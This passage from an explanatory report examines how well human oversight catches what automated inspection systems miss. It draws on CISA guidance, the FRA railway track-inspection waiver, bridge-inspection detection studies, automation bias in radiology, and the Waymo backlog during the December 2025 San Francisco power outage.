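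Operators who want advice before 2027 can consult CISA's voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, wrote it with other US agencies and those of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and generators.

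CISA describes drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data that its training data did not represent, for example after a change in the production process. It recommends logging inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds, and regularly validating and updating models. However, updates can also weaken a detector. In the water treatment experiments, some updates removed most of a detector's ability to find attacks, so an operator would need to test detection again after each update.

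The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". CISA wants operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It adds that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. It recommends training them to check outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. This is probably the most useful advice in the document, because a person who looks only at the model's output has no independent way to notice what the model missed. CISA also asks operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, as in the earlier example, where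 fewer than 2% of alarms were real.

CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, and planning how to bypass or replace a failed model. A threshold works only if someone can measure the model's performance, and a model that missed cracks would seem to perform well until someone found them.

CISA's worked example has a similar gap. A fictional operator considers a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only stated risk is replacing equipment too early. The success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The requirements include "reliable predictive failure detection" but specify no minimum detection rate. Missed failures would show up as downtime only after the generator had failed.

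### Lloyd's Register on inspection

Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore structures, has published a guidance note on AI in non-destructive examination, the family of methods that includes ultrasonic testing. The note recommends practices for developing, validating, deploying and governing these systems. It is advisory and leaves existing qualification requirements in place.

Lloyd's Register holds that qualified personnel and their organisations remain responsible for inspection results. This is compatible with the view of ENIQ, the European nuclear qualification network, that the model is responsible for areas it does not flag, because ENIQ is referring to the task of detecting flaws there, not to accountability for missing them.

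### The dispute over railway track

US regulators have had to decide how much human track inspection automated systems can replace. Federal rules require two visual inspections a week on busier track. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railways, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to reduce this to two a month where railways also ran automated measurements monthly. The FRA had turned down several earlier requests to expand automated inspection, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*.

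Much of this equipment is not a learned component. Sensors on a train measure the track's geometry under the train's weight, including the distance between the rails and their alignment. A defect is a measurement outside the written limits for the track's permitted speed. Senators worried about the request noted in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) that the technology has existed since the 1970s. The equipment's blind spots come from what its sensors measure, whereas a crack model's also come from its training data. Either way, a clean result gives inspectors no information about defects that the machine cannot detect.

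According to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the track workers' union says that automated inspection can detect 26% of track defects and that only people can detect the other 74%. A statement quoted by WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, lists washouts, defective ties and missing fasteners among the problems a geometry car cannot detect. The list is plausible, but the percentages are harder to use because they could refer to kinds of defect or to individual defects. Neither count would show which defects derail trains.

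The railways' figures also leave open whether visual inspections can be reduced safely. An AAR spokesman said in FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that automated inspection had in some cases cut geometry defects by 90%. That is good evidence that frequent measurement helps with geometry. The union does not dispute this, and it also wants more frequent automated inspection, but with no reduction in visual checks. The AAR also said in FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* that 2025 was the safest year on record by several measures, with historic lows in derailments and track-caused accidents. But for nearly all of that year, the full visual inspection rules still applied except on routes under earlier waivers.

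### The regulator's decision

The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025, for five years. Railways may reduce visual inspections from twice a week to once a week if they measure the track's geometry at least monthly. A qualified person must review the data, and somebody must verify every defect on site.

The waiver also has an automatic fallback. A railway must have no more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 severe defects, which are those that require a speed reduction of two or more classes. For a group of lines with 1,000 miles tested, the limits are 20 defects in total and one severe defect. If the railway exceeds either limit, it must return to the normal inspection schedule the following week. The AAR had wanted a two-month grace period.

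This rule is much more definite than CISA's advice to set thresholds, but its limits apply only to defects that the machines measure. If missing fasteners accumulated because there were fewer visual inspections, the defect count would not rise until the track had moved out of shape.

The effect of fewer visual inspections depends on how good the inspectors are. Suppose inspections are evenly spaced and a visible defect appears at a random time. The table gives the average number of days until an inspector finds it.

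| Visual inspections | Inspector finds every defect | Inspector finds half each time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Once a week (granted) | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Twice a month (requested) | 7.6 | 23 |

An inspector who checks the track carefully once a week would thus find defects sooner than one who rushes through it twice a week. In 2021, a passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that investigators partly blamed worn rail and other track defects, which the railway's inspector had probably missed because of his workload. The investigators also criticised the FRA for not setting rules on inspectors' workloads.

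The FRA describes the waiver as a way to collect data, but the data may come slowly. Several railways in its earlier test programmes never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so those tests could not show whether a reduction was safe. CSX planned to start using the waiver in July 2026 on more than 3,000 route miles. According to the union, Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, has been under the waiver since 2 August, but in October the company said that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. Two trains have derailed near Altoona since 2 August. If the company is right, neither those derailments nor any trouble-free months on the line would be evidence of whether reduced inspection is safe.

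### Evidence that the human check works

| Rule | Status | What people must or should do | Evidence on the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for infrastructure | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Documents showing that the design allows oversight |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Take part in decisions, check outputs, take over when AI fails | None required |
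| Lloyd's Register guidance | Advisory | Remain responsible for inspection results | None required |
| FRA waiver | Binding on railways that use it | Inspect weekly, review the data, verify each defect | Monthly reports on inspections, defects and derailments |

The AI Act requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee a system. Future standards might require providers to give evidence of this, such as the share of planted errors that trained overseers catch. Without such a standard, a provider can comply by supplying a suitable screen, a manual and a way to stop the system, and the operator can comply by assigning a trained person to use them.

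Nuclear qualification is stricter than any of the four because the analysts at Ringhals had to pass a blind trial with the software. The trial covered only specified flaws, however. The FRA's waiver is the strictest of the four. It requires railways to report whether a machine or a person found each defect, and to report every derailment on the lines concerned within 24 hours. But on-site verification exposes only false alarms, and a derailment is a very late sign of a missed defect.

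The FRA could use its existing powers to measure how well the railway's human inspectors detect visible defects. Its own inspectors may examine the track, and it may pause the waiver if their findings differ significantly from the railway's. If they examined random stretches within a day of the weekly inspection and found 40 visible defects, of which the railway had recorded 30, the railway's detection rate would be about 75%. The FRA could use such rates to judge whether one inspection a week was enough and to compare inspectors with heavy and light workloads.

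## How well people catch what automated systems miss

Rules that require human oversight assume that a person will notice at least some of what a model misses. Researchers can test this by having inspectors examine structures with known defects. In the largest such trial on steel bridges, inspectors working without a model missed about a third of the cracks. A person can still improve a lot on a model's results, but only by independently examining what the model classified as sound.

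### Inspectors on test bridges

The United States had inspected its bridges under national standards for about thirty years before anyone comprehensively tested how reliable the inspections were. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the condition of the deck, superstructure and substructure from 0 to 9. On average, each part received four or five different ratings. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that 95% of ratings fall within two points of the average, so a part with an average rating of 5 could get a 3 from one inspector and a 7 from another.

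In a more thorough task, 42 inspectors examined part of a disused steel bridge at close range, using a lift and ladders. The researchers had planted an imitation crack at a small weld and removed the head of a rivet. All 42 reported failing paint and 98% reported corrosion, but only 3 found the crack and only 2 noticed the missing rivet head. Most of the inspectors said they had been as thorough as on a normal job. When the researchers asked beforehand what defects to expect on such a bridge, only 24% mentioned cracked welds.

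A test with one planted crack cannot show how detection depends on crack size. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) used 147 painted specimens containing 70 cracks, between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long (1.3 to 13.7 centimetres). The specimens were short pieces of girder and plate, hung about 25 feet up on a frame that the researchers built at Purdue University to imitate a two-span steel highway bridge. Inspectors wore safety equipment and worked from a lift, while a wooden deck blocked the light and braces got in their way.

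| Inspection | Inspectors | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the ground | 11 | 4% |
| Up close, weathering steel (left unpainted to form a protective rust) | 11 | 11% |
| Up close, painted steel, all cracks | 30 | 65% |
| Painted steel, cracks of ½ to 1 inch | 30 | 46% |
| Painted steel, cracks of 5 to 5½ inches | 30 | 91% |

On the painted steel, the best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks and the worst found 22. A curve fitted to all the results gives a 50% chance of detecting a crack 1 inch long and a 90% chance at 5½ inches. Some cracks were much harder to find than their length suggests. All 30 inspectors missed one crack that was 3¼ inches long, while 23 found the shortest crack, which was at a rivet hole.

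The detection rates for short cracks are probably too high, because 17 of the 24 cracks shorter than about 1½ inches were at rivet holes, where cracks were detected about 16 percentage points more often than others of the same length. The researchers had cut the rivet-hole cracks with a wire but had grown the others by repeatedly loading the steel. The rate for weathering steel is probably too low, because rust slowly covered the cracks. On a bridge in use, traffic keeps opening and closing a crack, which exposes fresh metal.

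Inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks each that did not exist, with a range from 14 to 268. Only about a third of an average inspector's reports were correct. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more real cracks, so the differences between inspectors were not just due to how readily they reported a crack. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse, if anything. An extra hour of inspection was associated with a chance of detection about four percentage points higher, though the extra time may not have been the cause. Since none of these factors predicted performance well, Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test on known cracks.

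### The fracture at Memphis

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi at Memphis. On 11 May 2021, inspectors checking its hanger cables saw that one of its tie girders had partly fractured. These steel boxes hold the ends of an arch together, and losing one could bring down the span. The road stayed closed for three months, and repairs cost about $10 million, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022).

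*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to weld repairs made before the bridge opened in about 1973. The repairs left two cracks, 6¾ and 8 inches long, on the inside of the girder. Checks during fabrication missed both. In 1982, an ultrasonic inspection of the same weld missed them again, although it recorded a much smaller flaw nearby, which the inspectors classified as acceptable. The inspectors and their method could evidently detect flaws smaller than the dangerous ones they missed.

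The cracks later broke through to the outer face in stages. A kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show the fracture, and drone video from May 2019 clearly does. By 2021, the weight of the bridge alone was stressing the remaining steel to about 80% of its yield strength.

The bridge had annual inspections throughout these years. In *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process and Vows to Increase Redundancies*, the Arkansas Department of Transportation blamed one employee, who had inspected the bridge in 2019 and 2020, and said it had dismissed him. According to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*, he replied that safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the fracture. ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication* reports that the department's later review also faulted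 managers, who had not acted on colleagues' concerns about his work.

Two inspections by the same person gave much less protection than two by different people would have, whoever was at fault, because whatever kept him from seeing the fracture in 2019 was likely to do so again in 2020.

The drone video is the best argument in this case for using a model. The firm that filmed it was inspecting the cables, and nobody noticed the fracture in the video for two years. As at Civaux, people eventually found the damage while looking for something else. Software that checked every frame for cracks would have covered the girder as well as the cables, and a trained model has a reasonable chance of detecting a wide fracture in a painted girder.

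### Rare targets

Inspectors on a real bridge probably do worse than those at Purdue, because real cracks are much rarer. The Purdue inspectors knew they were taking a test, and the frame had nearly one crack for every two specimens. Most participants told Campbell and colleagues that they had come across very few real fatigue cracks in their careers.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched artificial images of baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets missed rose fourfold when the researchers reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer decided, so the volunteers did not miss targets because the images disappeared too soon.

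Trained professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, breast screening specialists looked for the same cancers in two settings. In one, cancers appeared in 1% of cases, which the specialists took to be real patients. In the other, an obvious laboratory test, cancers appeared in 50% of cases. They missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should be more careful with real patients than in a test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts radiologists' miss rates at up to 30%. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also fail to detect fake identity cards when these are rare.

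Even 1% is higher than the rate in many real tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The EPRI Journal describes ultrasonic scans of a reactor head in which signs of a problem take up about a quarter of an inch in four miles of data, or one part in a million. Analysts work through these scans in shifts around the clock, and an EPRI specialist says it matters whether they are at the start or the end of a shift.

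Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. The early explanation was that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues instead that searchers' attention drifts from the task. Requiring inspectors to record every doubtful mark should help if they have become too reluctant to report, but shorter sessions should help more if they have stopped concentrating.

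None of these experiments used bridge or weld inspectors, so the size of the effect in their work is unknown. They are probably affected too, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for road hazards.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

A model's answer can also mislead the person who is supposed to check it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer even when other evidence contradicts it, first drew attention in aviation. The NRC's January 2026 meeting, described earlier, included a talk on human factors and AI in inspection, but the clearest measurements of this bias in experts come from radiology.

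*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram appeared beside a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

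| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the advice was wrong. The experiment compared correct advice with wrong advice, so part of each gap may come from correct advice improving the ratings. The researchers also invented the advice and made it wrong far more often than a product in use should be. A real system that was rarely wrong could produce fewer errors in total, but people might also trust it more, which would make each of its errors harder to catch.

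Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so smaller effects on the experts could have gone unnoticed.

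The aneurysm study tested only false alarms, which are easier to catch than misses because a mark shows the reader where to look. The same is true of the graffiti that a model marked as a crack.

### A model that misses one flaw in ten

The value of the human check depends on a quantity that operators seldom measure, the person's miss rate on the flaws that the model missed:

share of flaws that both miss = model's miss rate × person's miss rate on those flaws.

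Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and the model misses 100 of them. The person misses 35% of flaws when working alone, about the same as the average Purdue inspector. The table compares three arrangements, assuming the person never dismisses a flaw the model correctly flagged.

| What the person does | Person's miss rate on the model's 100 misses | Flaws that both miss | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
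| Reviews everything, and misses flaws independently of the model | 35% | 35 | 96.5% |
| Sees only the images that the model flagged | 100% | 100 | 90% |
| Reviews everything, but overlooks the same flaws as the model | 100% | 100 | 90% |

An inspector who sees only flagged images cannot catch flaws that the model missed. The inspector can remove false alarms but may also dismiss real flaws, which lowers the detection rate. If the model finds 900 of 1,000 flaws and the inspector wrongly rejects 5% of those 900, the combined detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%.

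Having a person review everything also adds nothing if they miss every flaw that the model missed. Complete overlap is unlikely, but some is normal because certain flaws, such as a faint crack in deep shadow, are hard for both to detect. Automation bias increases the overlap, since an inspector who has already read "no crack" may search less carefully. If the model misses 100 flaws and the person misses 70 of those, twice as many get past both as the 35 expected if their misses were independent.

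A new kind of flaw makes the difference larger. If the 100 missed flaws are all map cracking, which the model has never learned to recognise, an independent reviewer would find 65 of them at the usual rate and would soon notice a pattern. An operator who reviewed only flagged images would find none and would have no reason to retrain the model.

Nuclear inspection in the United States may adopt a review of this kind. Czeszumska (2025), in *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, outlines a possible qualification test in which the candidate reviews the areas that the model flagged. Czeszumska also lists fatigue, distraction and a lack of independent review among the factors that have contributed to analysts missing flaws. The model should reduce fatigue and distraction by leaving the analyst much less data to read. The slides also present the model as an efficient way to obtain an independent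 review, but it provides one only if somebody still reads all the data separately.

Screening has the advantage of making flaws more common in the images a person reviews. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images show a flaw, and the model flags 3,000 images, including 90 of the flawed ones. About 1 in 33 flagged images shows a flaw, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening, so the prevalence effect should be weaker. The remaining 97,000 images contain 10 flawed ones, or 1 in 9,700. Anyone who reviews those images as a safeguard is looking for flaws that are nearly ten times as rare as in the original set, in images the model has already classified as sound.

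### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The simplest way to keep a person's judgment independent is to hide the model's answer until the person has recorded their own. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways to use AI in screening. AI can replace one of two independent readers, sort cases by how suspicious they look, or show its findings to the reader before they decide. Only the first keeps the human reading free of the model's influence. According to the study, sorting can subconsciously change how readily a radiologist reports a cancer, and showing the findings involves the most interaction between the radiologist and the AI.

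The experiments on wrong advice only indirectly support having inspectors record a judgment before they see the model's answer, because they show the harm from advice but do not test this remedy. An inspector could also abandon a correct first judgment after seeing the answer. A procedure can prevent this by sending every disagreement to a further examination, for instance with a different probe, instead of asking the inspector to reconsider.

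The drawback is that the person has to review everything again, and operators often buy the model to reduce that work. An operator could require a full blind review for one structure in ten and for every structure of an unfamiliar type. Comparing the person's answers with the model's would also give an estimate of how often the person catches what the model misses, provided that somebody finds out which answer was right whenever they disagree.

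### Random audits

Another option is to have people check a random sample of the images the model passed. This works well for finding common errors but usually misses rare flaws. With 10 flaws in 97,000 unflagged images, an audit of 1,000 images has about a 10% chance of including even one, and a reviewer who finds 65% of flaws might still miss it. The audit would have to cover about a quarter of the images to have a 95% chance of including at least one flaw.

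Operators can improve these odds by choosing part of the sample deliberately. They could check more images of members whose failure would bring down the bridge, and of structures least like those in the training data. The rest of the sample still needs to be random, because operators may be wrong about where flaws are likely.

Audits work much better for checking how people carry out inspections. If an inspector skips the same girder on every visit, a single repeat inspection by someone else can expose the error. At Memphis, a second inspector in September 2019 could have found the fracture, which was already visible from a drone.

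### Planted flaws

Another approach, long modeled on airport security, is to insert artificial targets among the real cases, which makes the search less monotonous and more likely to turn something up. The evidence that this improves detection is disappointing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted targets against double screening, in which two people check each case, and found that planted targets gave no better sensitivity. They might still improve on a single reader working without them.

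*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in another study, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only change that increased the detection of rare targets was interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. These are a serious problem in breast screening, where they can lead to further tests for healthy women. They may be more acceptable in weld inspection, where they usually lead to another scan, but they are harder to accept in bridge inspection when inspectors already make 90 false calls in a day.

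Planted flaws are more clearly useful for measurement. If an operator plants 40 flaws and the inspectors find 26, their detection rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 80%. That estimate is imprecise but much better than none. The Federal Highway Administration got its result of 3 in 42 the same way, using a single artificial crack.

The operator should test inspectors on flaws that the model has missed. Engineers could mix scans or photographs of these confirmed flaws into the inspectors' normal work and count how many the inspectors find. This directly measures the second factor in the formula above. Some of the planted flaws should be of kinds that were absent from the model's training data and that the inspectors don't expect. The operator has to keep a secure list of what it planted, so that nobody closes a bridge because of a planted flaw or dismisses a real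 one as a test.

### When many cases need a person at once

Even a reliable reviewer cannot help with a case still waiting in a queue. Waymo's driverless taxi service had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025) and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's software already treated a crossing with a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car may occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed replies. Some waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended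 the service and told its cars to pull over.

The system could handle each dark signal on its own, and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this time an unusual number of signals failed together. Safety calculations that treat requests for help as independent events don't account for a single cause that can trigger hundreds of them.

A backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 5 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If an outage raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person.

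The real delays may have had further causes. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith's analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which they could not do if the system assigned requests in order of arrival. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but does not give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of staff, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

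Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company will change its software. Waymo says its cars will receive information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This replaces hundreds of separate confirmations with one piece of shared information. It should work well for power cuts, which are now a known condition, but it won't help with the next unforeseen event that affects the whole fleet. An error in the shared information would also reach every car.

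To handle simultaneous requests, companies must staff for the peak. In the example above, twenty people could answer 40 requests a minute, enough to prevent the backlog, but on a normal day they would be busy only an eighth of the time. Few companies will pay for that many people permanently. They could instead train other employees to help in an emergency and rehearse with realistic numbers of requests. Smith and a co-author had already called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications.

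The system also needs a safe state that does not depend on a quick reply. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. Waiting is usually safe for a model that monitors a bridge, but an earthquake could produce urgent flags on hundreds of bridges in an hour. The operator would need to decide beforehand which bridges engineers check first and which ones close to traffic until someone has inspected them.
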